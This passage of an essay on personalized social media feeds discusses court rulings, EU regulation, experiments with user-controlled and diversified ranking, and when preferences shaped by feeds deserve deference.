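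A teenager in New Mexico may therefore get treatment paid for by Meta while her feed keeps adapting to her clicks. Biedscheid wasn't deferring to her choices, because none of the judge's reasons for restraint was that she wants the feed. The outcome is also hard to reconcile with Davila's ruling, because restricting a feed that expresses nothing should raise few First Amendment problems. Neither judge's decision binds the other, but they could still agree that legislatures should act, since Davila let a legislature's restriction stand and Biedscheid called for legislation.

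### How much rests on disputed science?

Davila's ruling doesn't depend on whether feeds cause harm, so doubts about the evidence of harm don't weaken it. New Mexico's order is more vulnerable to those doubts. A National Academies report in evidence at the trial listed other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation.

Zachary Ward, a health science expert for the state, estimated that 1 in 10 New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 have at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. By his estimate, these children make up 21% of those with any such concern. Together, the figures imply that nearly half of children that age have at least one, so the category must be broad. Ward adjusted for other causes recorded in the state's 2023 youth survey and reviewed the medical literature. But a survey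 taken at one time can't show whether heavy use came before a teenager's unhappiness, and the UK study of 17,409 young people found small links in both directions.

The court also heard little evidence that would separate the effects of ranking from those of the apps' other features. Its findings group recommendation algorithms with notifications, autoplay, infinite scroll and visible likes. A judge can reasonably hold a company responsible for a combination of features without knowing how much each contributes, but a judgment on that basis is weak evidence that ranking in particular gives teenagers new preferences.

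### A choice of feeds in Europe

European Union law relies less on whether a feed mirrors its users or influences them. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. This rule covers adults as well as minors, and it lets people choose between feeds, so their clicks within one feed are not the only choice that counts. Ines could use this option to get a duller feed at night. It would do less for Daniel, who would keep the accounts he already follows. Many people may never use it, since most users of X were on its default feed when the experiment there began.

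The Act also comes closer than the American cases to protecting autonomy directly. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". That wording doesn't require intent, but it is less clear how far it applies to ranking as well as to buttons and menus.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed the risks to the well-being of its users, including vulnerable adults. The finding is not final, and TikTok can respond to it. Even in this case, the Commission was mainly concerned about harm to health.

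### Harm without lost autonomy, and the reverse

Harm and loss of autonomy can occur separately. A 15-year-old might wholeheartedly love a feed, for good reasons, and still become ill from lack of sleep. The company could be liable to her even though her preference was her own. Ines, by contrast, disowns her late-night viewing, but SB 976 doesn't cover adults, and a court may not recognize an hour of lost sleep as an injury.

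SB 976 also leaves open whether the preferences minors form through feeds are autonomous, because it lets parents allow the feed. Nelson points out that families who don't share California's worries can opt out. But a parent's consent can't make Owen's wish to leave school more autonomous, even if it makes the feed lawful.

Daniel's case would be the hardest for an American court. If false or one-sided posts changed his mind, the harm came from what people said, and a law against it would restrict speech far more directly than a limit on personalization or autoplay does. American law can more easily regulate influences that work regardless of what a post says, such as a design that keeps someone watching whatever comes next. These influences are also among the most likely to bypass a person's reasons. So the American cases are not about autonomy, but they may protect people's control over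 their habits more than their control over their opinions.

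## Can feeds be redesigned to follow what users endorse?

Judge Biedscheid did not order changes to Meta's ranking algorithm, but researchers and platforms have already built feeds that rank posts by something other than predicted engagement. Only some of these redesigns involve asking users what they want. This matters because a feed can become calmer or more accurate without giving people more control over how it influences them.

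### Ranking by the user's own values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones, such as tradition and independent thought, far apart. The ranking then takes four steps:

1. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more).
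2. A language model, GPT-4o, scores how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6.
3. The program multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and keeps the platform's order for ties.

The woman whose feed put a quarrel about a parking ban above a guide to fixing a radiator might give caring a weight of 1, independent action 0.5 and power −0.5. If the model scores the guide 2 for caring and 4 for independent action, the guide's total is 2 + 2 = 4. If the parking post scores 3 for independent action and 4 for power, its total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The guide now comes first, however likely she is to reply to the parking post.

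The model's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical rater's were. But the model gives a 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that oppose it. The woman could therefore use the caring slider to rank caring posts above cruel ones, but not to rank cruel posts below neutral ones.

In the first experiment, 141 American X users answered a questionnaire about their values. For each person, the program took about 270 posts from their ranked feed and made two lists of 20, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value the person held strongly. Participants picked the list with more posts reflecting that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right about 90% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was not upsetting others.

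In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They identified their own feed in 72.6% of trials when they had changed one slider, and in 61.5% when they had changed more. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, a 61.5% success rate means they recognized their feed only about 23% of the time, because half of their guesses in the other 77% of trials would be right by luck.

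People who could move all 19 sliders tended to choose settings that matched their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. This suggests the settings expressed something they cared about. But both experiments tested whether people could recognize a feed, not whether they preferred it or would still use it a month later. X had also already selected every post.

### A calmer feed that asks nothing of its users

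Few people will ever set 19 sliders, so a better default could reach many more. William Brady and colleagues tested one on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply ranking algorithms. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of the major platforms, and one was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the few extreme users who post a great deal.

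The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed consistently contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, users of the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The engagement feed also led people to overestimate how much their network disliked the other party and to underestimate how acceptable others found toxic posts. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady suggests that toxic posts often attract criticism, so people who see the arguments conclude that their network disapproves. Correcting such mistakes would help people act on good reasons. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed did not significantly change what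 people posted, liked or shared.

The two accounts differ on how much the researchers judged content. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady saying that they made no "top-down decision about content itself", while Northwestern University says that the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. In both accounts, the researchers, not the users, decided whose voices should count for less. That people enjoyed the feed more doesn't show that they endorsed this decision, since Ines also enjoys many of her midnight videos.

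### Telling the feed what you want

When a feed learns from people's behavior, they may avoid posts they would otherwise open. *PILOT* (2025) cites research in which people did this for fear of changing their later recommendations. Until recently, they had few other ways to steer their feeds, because most controls only removed unwanted posts (*Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 2026).

Platforms now let people instruct a feed in words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a tool that lists the topics the system has inferred a person likes and lets them type what they want more or less of. The tool covered only short videos at first, and the whole app from June 2026. According to an Instagram statement reposted by Civic Tech Field Guide, ranking systems store posts as coordinates on a kind of map, with similar posts close together, and the tool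 became possible because language models can now describe an area of that map in ordinary language.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can adjust their feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", according to Digital Watch's *Threads users can now personalise algorithms with Dear Algo feature*. *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026) describes a private version from June, with requests that last one, three or seven days. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook added a chatbot prompt for the same purpose in October.

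The platforms still decide what users may request and how much each request counts. Instagram's tool doesn't let users request more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Facebook combines written requests with its existing signals, so users can't tell when an instruction might stop working (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*).

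Evidence on how many people use the new tools is scarce. Instagram's announcement gives no figures. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* cites earlier studies in which people rarely adopted such controls, because they were hard to use or didn't work well. In June, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, showed prototypes in which a swipe opens the tool, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

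The best test of whether user controls change recommendations looked at TikTok's older controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* copied the viewing history of one automated account onto several others to compare what happened when accounts with the same history behaved differently. The original account had watched every video it received about cooking, fitness or sports betting. Skipping such videos or marking them "Not Interested" reduced how many appeared. But when accounts started watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds again, especially if the topic was cooking or fitness.

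That response suits someone who has changed her mind, but not someone who has relapsed, and a platform can't tell the two apart from a viewing record. Trattner therefore wants platforms to treat a deliberate correction differently from other signals. If a user excludes a topic for a month, reading one related article should not cancel the exclusion. The European Commission's voluntary guidelines on protecting minors already recommend that users' feedback have lasting effects.

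MySky, a feed on Bluesky built by Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, lets users set where posts come from and how much predicted engagement counts compared with how constructive a post is. DiResta and Kramer (2026) report in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that more than 60,000 people use it daily, but that figure doesn't show how many change the settings.

### What a useful explanation would say

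People can't correct a feed if they don't know what it is responding to, and Brown argues that feeds should be explainable as well as controllable. Many explanations are too general to help people make corrections. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* says that a model selects about 100 videos, predicts which ones a person will find relevant and valuable, and ranks them by score. That description applies to every video the system recommends. Instagram's new labels, such as "From Running", are more specific, but they name an interest without showing what led the system to infer it.

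Suppose Daniel asks why his feed is showing him a report of a burglary by an immigrant. A useful answer, with invented numbers, would tell him that:

- the post ranked first mainly because the system predicted that he would reply to it
- without his replies to similar posts last month, it would have ranked about 40th
- the system chose it from 300 local crime reports, of which 12 involved immigrants
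- he can exclude the topic for a month without losing the accounts he follows, and popular local posts will take its place.

The platform could work out the second point by rerunning the ranking without those replies. The third would be a warning to Daniel not to treat his feed as a sample of local crime. The last follows Trattner, who says a control should make clear what it covers, how long it lasts and what will fill the space. Daniel probably wouldn't want all this under every post. Facebook users in *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) preferred explanations they could ask for and that came with choices, and one warned against too much information.

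### Would people steer well, and would platforms let them?

Even a clear control doesn't help people who never open it. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) adds that people may sense that something is wrong with a feed without knowing which setting to change. Controls still help the minority who use them, but they don't justify a harmful default for everyone else.

People who do use controls might ask for a narrower feed. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this in 2021 with 102 Americans. Everyone voted 30 political articles up or down, and half could also use sliders to adjust the topics and political slant of their recommendations. Among the two thirds whose recommendations started out most extreme, people with sliders made them about 0.4 points less extreme on a scale from 0 to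 2. The remaining third's recommendations became slightly more extreme.

The range of political views also shrank, but by almost the same amount with sliders as without them (0.17 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the sliders don't seem to have caused this, although the study was small. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can mute a value. That would preserve variety by overruling some users, so it would need a justification other than respect for their wishes.

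Platforms may resist changes that cost them money. The Decoder reports that when Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile posts on X, people spent slightly less time there and gave fewer likes. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that in Stray and colleagues' longer test, engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, leaving the average about the same. The cost may therefore be small, but it probably varies by platform.

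Controls over topics may be profitable because, as Сизов observes, they help platforms show people what they are most likely to watch. This makes platforms more willing to offer the controls, but it also limits how much the controls can help Ines. If she asked for more comedy, the feed could still show her the comedy that is hardest to stop watching.

A feed could also follow Daniel's instructions exactly, even though those instructions came from a year of using it. He might now give the safety of society the highest possible weight and receive more of the posts that made him worry about it. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts would check his feed against what he used to want, but he may no longer want his earlier preferences to count. A month without recommended posts about immigration would be a less intrusive check. If he still followed the issue in his local paper, he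 would know that his concern didn't depend on daily prompting, though it could still rest on a false belief.

### Who decides what the feed is for?

A redesigned feed helps people control how it will influence them if they can choose its goal, see whether it is meeting that goal and change the goal later.

| Remedy | What it asks of the user | Evidence so far | Who sets the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
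| Diversified-extremity ranking | Nothing | Less toxic content, and more enjoyment after the election | Researchers |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Nothing | Simulations only | Designers, who choose the baseline |
| Chronological feed | Choosing whom to follow | Less outrage on Bluesky, but more untrustworthy content on Facebook in 2020 | The user, through followed accounts |
| Milli and colleagues' ranking by stated preference | Rating posts | A less angry feed, but fewer posts from political opponents | The user, in answer to the designers' question |
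| Value sliders | Weighting up to 19 values | People recognize the result more often than chance | The user, from the designers' list |
| Topic controls and written requests | Noticing a problem and describing it | On TikTok, rejected topics often returned | The user and the platform, which still counts clicks |

Remedies that require no action from users replace one designer's aims with another's. They may still be worth adopting, because a less harmful default can help people who never change their settings. But those people still depend on the platform, which could change the ranking back without asking them.

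*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users, creators and others affected by a feed should help design it, instead of only testing what designers have already chosen. This would make a shared default more legitimate, but it wouldn't give each person control over her own feed, since the group might want something different.

Ines needs an instruction that still applies when she is tired. In the afternoon, she could tell the app to stop recommending videos after eleven at night. At midnight she could change the limit for the following day, but she couldn't lift it for that night. Many participants in the digital addiction experiment chose limits of roughly this kind and kept them. If the platform weighs her request against her latest clicks, it will treat her midnight viewing as a reason to ignore the request.

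## When do feed-formed preferences deserve deference?

If Ines's app enforced the limit she set in the afternoon, it would defer to one of her preferences by overruling another. Ignoring the limit could also count as deferring to her, since she does want to watch at midnight. We need to know what deferring to a preference would involve before asking whether it deserves deference.

### Four kinds of deference

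Deferring to a preference can mean at least four things:

- leaving the person free to act on it
- counting its satisfaction as good for the person
- using it as a target for the feed
- counting it in public decisions, such as elections and regulation.

A preference can deserve one of these kinds of deference without the others. An adult who smokes may be entitled to buy cigarettes even though smoking is bad for her. Someone may ask for daily reports on a distant war because she thinks she ought to know about it. Her request is a reasonable target for her feed even if the reports make her miserable. Ruth's Sundays at the pottery wheel may be very good for her, but that doesn't mean her feed should show her more pottery, since she might rather make pots than watch other people make them. A citizen's vote counts in full even if she chose her side because of a false post and will be worse off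 if it wins.

The four kinds of deference rest on different grounds. A person's freedom depends mainly on who has authority over her life, and her vote depends on her standing as an equal. What is good for her is a separate question, and she can be wrong about it. Learning that a preference came from a feed might therefore weaken the claim that satisfying it benefits her without weakening her right to act on it.

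### From choice to benefit

The usual defense of recommender systems is that people choose what they prefer, and that getting what they prefer makes them better off. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, an article by a group of economists in Tech Policy Press, traces this reasoning to welfare economics and argues that companies rely on it, usually without saying so, whenever they design a platform to raise engagement.

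Khosrowi and Beck call the defense "severely undertheorized and defective". Its standard for recommender systems is how well off they leave people, measured by how far they satisfy people's preferences. This requires an account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommender research has no coherent account and relies on old economic theories that decades of behavioral science and philosophy have contradicted.

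Either step can fail. Ines's choices at midnight are a poor guide to what she prefers overall, and some preferences have nothing to do with the welfare of the person who holds them. Suppose Daniel sees a post about a stranger's court case abroad, hopes that she wins, and never hears of it again. If she wins, he gets what he wanted, but his life is no better. Researchers would need a theory of which preferences bear on welfare, and Khosrowi and Beck complain that most researchers lack an explicit theory.

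Their argument doesn't show that feeds make people worse off. A platform could stop appealing to preferences and show directly that its users learn things, enjoy themselves and sleep well. But it would then have to measure those outcomes, and records of clicks would no longer be enough.

### When a feed makes its own predictions come true

Khosrowi and Beck also question whether recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. One reason to doubt this is that a feed's predictions can be self-fulfilling, meaning that they help cause what they predict. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* takes its main example from a school experiment published in 1968. The researchers picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that a test had shown these children were about to make remarkable progress. Eight months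 later, the selected pupils' IQ scores had risen more than those of their peers. The proposed explanation is that the teachers had treated them differently.

Acting on a prediction can change the thing predicted, as when a teacher gives a promising pupil harder work and the pupil learns more. It can also change only the measurement, as when the teacher grades the same essay more generously. If a feed predicts that Ruth will like pottery and shows her a hundred videos, she may come to like it. Even if she doesn't, pottery will make up more of her viewing record because the feed offers her more of it.

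Suppose that Ruth would initially finish 20% of either pottery or woodworking videos. The platform predicts that she will like pottery and shows her pottery videos, and after a few months she finishes 60% of them. If it had chosen woodworking, she would have come to finish 60% of those videos instead. In both cases, the platform could report that it had predicted her taste correctly, but its accuracy would not be evidence that it had found the hobby that suited her better.

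If a system helps create a preference, satisfying that preference doesn't prove that the system has succeeded. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the same point about AI systems in general. They argue that if we look only at whether people get what they want, we can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes their wants to fit its own objective. Measuring engagement doesn't reveal the difference either. Carroll and colleagues observe that a feed could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as she stayed engaged.

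This limits the platform's claims but not Ruth's. A piano teacher also creates a taste and then satisfies it, and we judge her by whether her pupils play well and are glad they learned, rather than by how many lessons they book. Ruth has similar evidence from outside the feed, such as her pots and her continued attendance at her evening class. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that predictions which steer the world give developers and regulators new responsibilities. A sensible first responsibility would be to look for independent evidence of this sort.

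### Compared with what?

To say that a feed has shifted someone's preferences, we have to compare them with what they would have been without it. But every alternative to the feed would have shaped them too. Suppose Daniel's concern about immigration is now 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Daniel's concern | Apparent effect of his ranked feed |
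|---|---|---|
| What he thought two years ago | 40 | +30 |
| Two years of a random feed | 50 | +20 |
| Two years of a chronological feed | 65 | +5 |
| Two years without a feed | 75 | −5 |

His earlier opinion is a flawed baseline because people change for good reasons, and a system that held them to their old preferences would count Ruth's pottery as damage. Carroll and colleagues used initial preferences as one of their two baselines, but they call this proposal "very crude" and don't want a system that tries to keep people as they were.

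Their other baseline, the random feed, stands in for an ideal in which someone has access to all content, can take it all in, and has full control over how her preferences change. Nobody can observe such a person, so they use a feed that at least isn't designed to achieve anything. The substitute is rough because a random feed gives Daniel whatever people upload most, while the person in the ideal case would choose what to see.

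A chronological feed favors accounts that post often, and it shows accounts that a ranked feed may have persuaded him to follow. Without a feed, he would be left with his newspaper and his colleagues, who in this example talk about immigration all day. Studies of culture face the same difficulty. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, many of these studies have found that recommenders amplify some genres and neglect others, but they don't define a proper selection.

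*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how much the value of a system's actions can depend on whether we judge them by a person's earlier or later preferences. In its example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He rates being shown them at −100 before his conversion and +100 afterwards. If the system does this ten times, the ratings he gives at the time total 800, because only the first is negative. By his original preferences, the total is −1,000.

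Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse this intuition, even if the numbers stay the same. If the posts had taught Bob to enjoy exercise, for instance, many people would side with the later Bob. The researchers compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Each either led to influence that people might well object to or was so cautious that it often favored doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people generally manage to help friends who change, even without a theory of how to do it.

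The baseline problem is less serious if we use different baselines for different questions. A platform choosing between two feeds should compare those two. A legislature considering a ban should compare using the feed with what people would do instead. Each figure in the table could correctly answer some question about what the feed has done to Daniel. But none of them is his real opinion with the feed's influence removed, because something has influenced every opinion he has ever had. To decide whether his concern deserves deference, we would do better to look at his reasons for it.

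### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin object to all such baselines because they leave out what people think of the change. Some users welcome a shift in their tastes, whether or not a recommender caused it, and a system that prevented it could keep them stuck with preferences they want to change. They therefore propose consulting people's second-order desires, such as wanting to like mushrooms, and their preferences about how their preferences change. For example, someone may be happy to have her mind changed by an argument but not by repeated exposure to a slogan.

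In one proposed ideal, a recommender would predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it. Film classification already does something similar, though it warns viewers about a film's content rather than its effects on them. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it, much as Instagram's list of topics now does.

Item-by-item consent would require predicting how each post will affect a particular person, which nobody can do yet. The experiments on political feeds measured average effects over weeks, not what one post does to one person. Consent at a coarser level is more realistic. Ruth could tell her feed that she is glad to discover new crafts. Daniel could ask to see corrections to any post he has spent time on, and Ines could refuse anything designed to keep her up.

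A harder problem is that the feed may have influenced these answers too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could aim to change what people want to want, and so get them to approve of everything else. Appealing to a higher level of approval starts a regress, as it does in Frankfurt's account, because the feed could have shaped that level too, and few people have views beyond the second or third level.

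Ashton and Franklin note that preferences about preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. This stability offers some protection, but a feed she uses for two hours a day, for years, has many more chances to change her than a restaurant she walks past.

Another way to stop the regress is to ask what someone would want under good conditions, with full information, no pressure and time to think. But Franklin and colleagues argue that the choice of conditions depends on preferences about preferences. Some people feel most themselves when calm, and others when carried away. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. For example, a man who loves football may vaguely think he ought to read more without wanting to give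 up football.

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how AI systems may change people. One is that people should endorse the whole course of events when they look back on it with the preferences they end up with. Bob's conversion would pass this test, since the later Bob is delighted with it, so the test needs to be combined with the other limits they propose, including limits on manipulation.

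Because of the regress, no answer can prove that a preference is free of the feed's influence. The answers are still useful, but a "no" is better evidence than a "yes". If years of use tend to make people content with their feed, we would expect them to approve of it whether or not it has served them well. An objection that has survived those years is much stronger evidence, so the fact that Ines still minds is a good reason to believe her.

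### The case for full deference

People who would defer completely to adults' preferences can point out that preferences commonly come from outside sources. Brown adds that following other people's recommendations often seems rational and comes as a relief. We don't ask a man who discovered jazz through his older sister to prove that he would have liked it without her. On this view, if Ruth is entitled to act on her taste, it doesn't matter whether she got it from a sister or from a ranking formula.

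It is also unclear who could judge better than the users themselves. Engineers see what people click on, but not what an hour of comedy means to a nurse after a bad shift. Their employer also has a financial stake in the answer. Officials have their own interests, and feeds may have shaped their preferences too.

The most serious worry about discounting feed-formed preferences is that it encourages contempt. Anyone can say "You only think that because of your feed" about any opinion, and people will mostly say it about opinions they dislike. The experiment on X found a shift towards conservative positions, and the experiment with social media creators found one towards progressive positions. An official who discounted opinions because of their origin could use the first result to dismiss conservatives and the second to dismiss progressives. Neither experiment identifies which individuals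 changed their minds, so the official would also discount people who had held the same view for thirty years.

These arguments strongly support leaving adults free and counting their votes, but they are much weaker as advice to a platform. A company has to put posts in some order, and choosing any order, including one based on clicks, requires judgment. Full deference is also an incomplete guide when a person's preferences conflict. Someone who wants to defer to Ines still has to choose between what she asks for in the afternoon and what she does at night.

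### The case for discounting

We usually treat what people want as good evidence of what would benefit them, because they know their own lives and have a stake in how they go. That evidence is weaker when someone else created the desire and profits from it. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022) observes that a system meant to raise revenue is likely to favor preferences that make money.

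Discounting would also remove a bad incentive. Suppose one company spends heavily on videos that satisfy 80% of its viewers. A rival spends almost nothing and gradually gets its viewers used to cheap videos, until 80% of them are satisfied too. If regulators or investors count all satisfaction equally, the rival has done just as well for far less money, and other companies will copy it.

There are precedents for not taking preferences at face value. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health programs try to change the desire to smoke, and that feminist scholars have long questioned preferences about work and care that people form under unequal conditions. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it produces.

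But none of this justifies discounting a preference just because a feed helped form it. Smoking is a concern because it kills people and is hard to give up, and hidden influence is a concern because it is hidden. Ruth's interest in pottery raises neither concern. A rule based on origin would also miss some bad cases, such as a feed that keeps someone awake by exploiting a taste she already had. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, also makes the answer depend on the mechanism, arguing that designers need to understand what changed a preference before deciding whether to follow it.

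### Deference with conditions

A more discriminating view is that deference should depend on whether the person has had a chance to reflect, has the relevant information and could really leave the feed.

Reflection means considering the preference away from the feed, as Ruth does at her wheel or Ines does in the afternoon. It need not be long or philosophical. Information means knowing the facts behind the preference and roughly how the feed selects what to show. People often don't know how the feed does this. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites research by Dokoupil and Peska in which users' beliefs about what a recommender optimized differed substantially from what it actually optimized.

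A real chance to leave matters because staying is otherwise weak evidence of approval. If a woman's running club and her children's school post notices in the same app, she may open it daily without liking anything else about it. The platform could make her continued use better evidence of approval by letting her turn off the recommendations and keep the notices.

If we set these conditions very high, hardly anyone's preferences will meet them, with or without a feed. The conditions also shouldn't apply equally to all four kinds of deference. An adult shouldn't have to pass a test of reflection before she may watch a video or cast a vote, although the conditions can be stricter for adolescents, to whom others owe special duties of care. The burden of showing that a preference meets the conditions should fall mainly on whoever uses it to justify something. A company that says its feed is good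 for people because they want it should have to show that they still want it after a break, with better information and an easy way out. If it can't, its justification fails, but people are still free to use the feed.

In public decisions, votes count equally however voters' preferences were formed. But a regulator weighing the costs and benefits of autoplay has to decide how much an hour of viewing is worth to the viewer, and it can reasonably give less weight to hours that viewers would have paid to prevent. Adding up everyone's preferences in a formula doesn't remove the need for this judgment. As Stray and colleagues point out, someone still has to choose what people will vote on, so methods of collective choice don't relieve designers of responsibility.

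Critics may reply that officials could use "reflection" and "information" as an excuse to overrule people. That is a real danger, and the best protection is to limit what officials can do when a preference fails either test. They should offer the person another chance to think, a correction or a different feed to try, and then accept the person's answer.

### Pottery, politics and scrolling

| | Full deference | Discounting by origin | Deference with conditions |
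|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's pottery | Follow it | Give it less weight | Follow it, since it has lasted away from the feed |
| Daniel's politics | Count his vote and show him what he engages with | Give his concern less weight, perhaps even in politics | Count his vote in full, but check the facts before treating his concern as a guide |
| Ines's scrolling | No clear answer, because her preferences conflict | Depends on whether the feed created the desire | Leave her free, and follow the limit she set in the afternoon |

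Ruth's case is the easy one, and it would be wrong to discount her preference for pottery because of its origin. She could give up pottery tomorrow and lose only what she spent on a secondhand wheel. Her preference deserves all four kinds of deference, although the platform doesn't deserve full credit for how well things turned out.

Daniel's vote should count as much as anyone else's. His town council should also take his worry about safety seriously, without necessarily acting on every claim he has read. If he demands more patrols because of a burglary wave that never happened, the council owes him the real figures and an honest answer. His feed can keep showing him posts about immigration, because he says he wants them, but it should also show him the corrections. If he has seen these and his view hasn't changed, the platform has much better grounds for treating it as his considered view.

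The four kinds of deference differ most clearly in Ines's case. Nobody should take her phone away, but the feed shouldn't optimize for her midnight viewing, and a regulator shouldn't count all of it as a benefit to her. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch functional rather than intended, because the system is working as designed.

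The case is harder if her feed has persuaded her not to mind losing sleep. She is an adult, she may have been too strict with herself before, and she would now tell the platform to carry on. A reasonable test would be two weeks with the app off at night, if she were willing to try it. If she still thought the videos were worth it, the platform should accept her preference. The two weeks would influence her too, since being rested may change her view, but she could then compare the two ways of spending her nights from experience.
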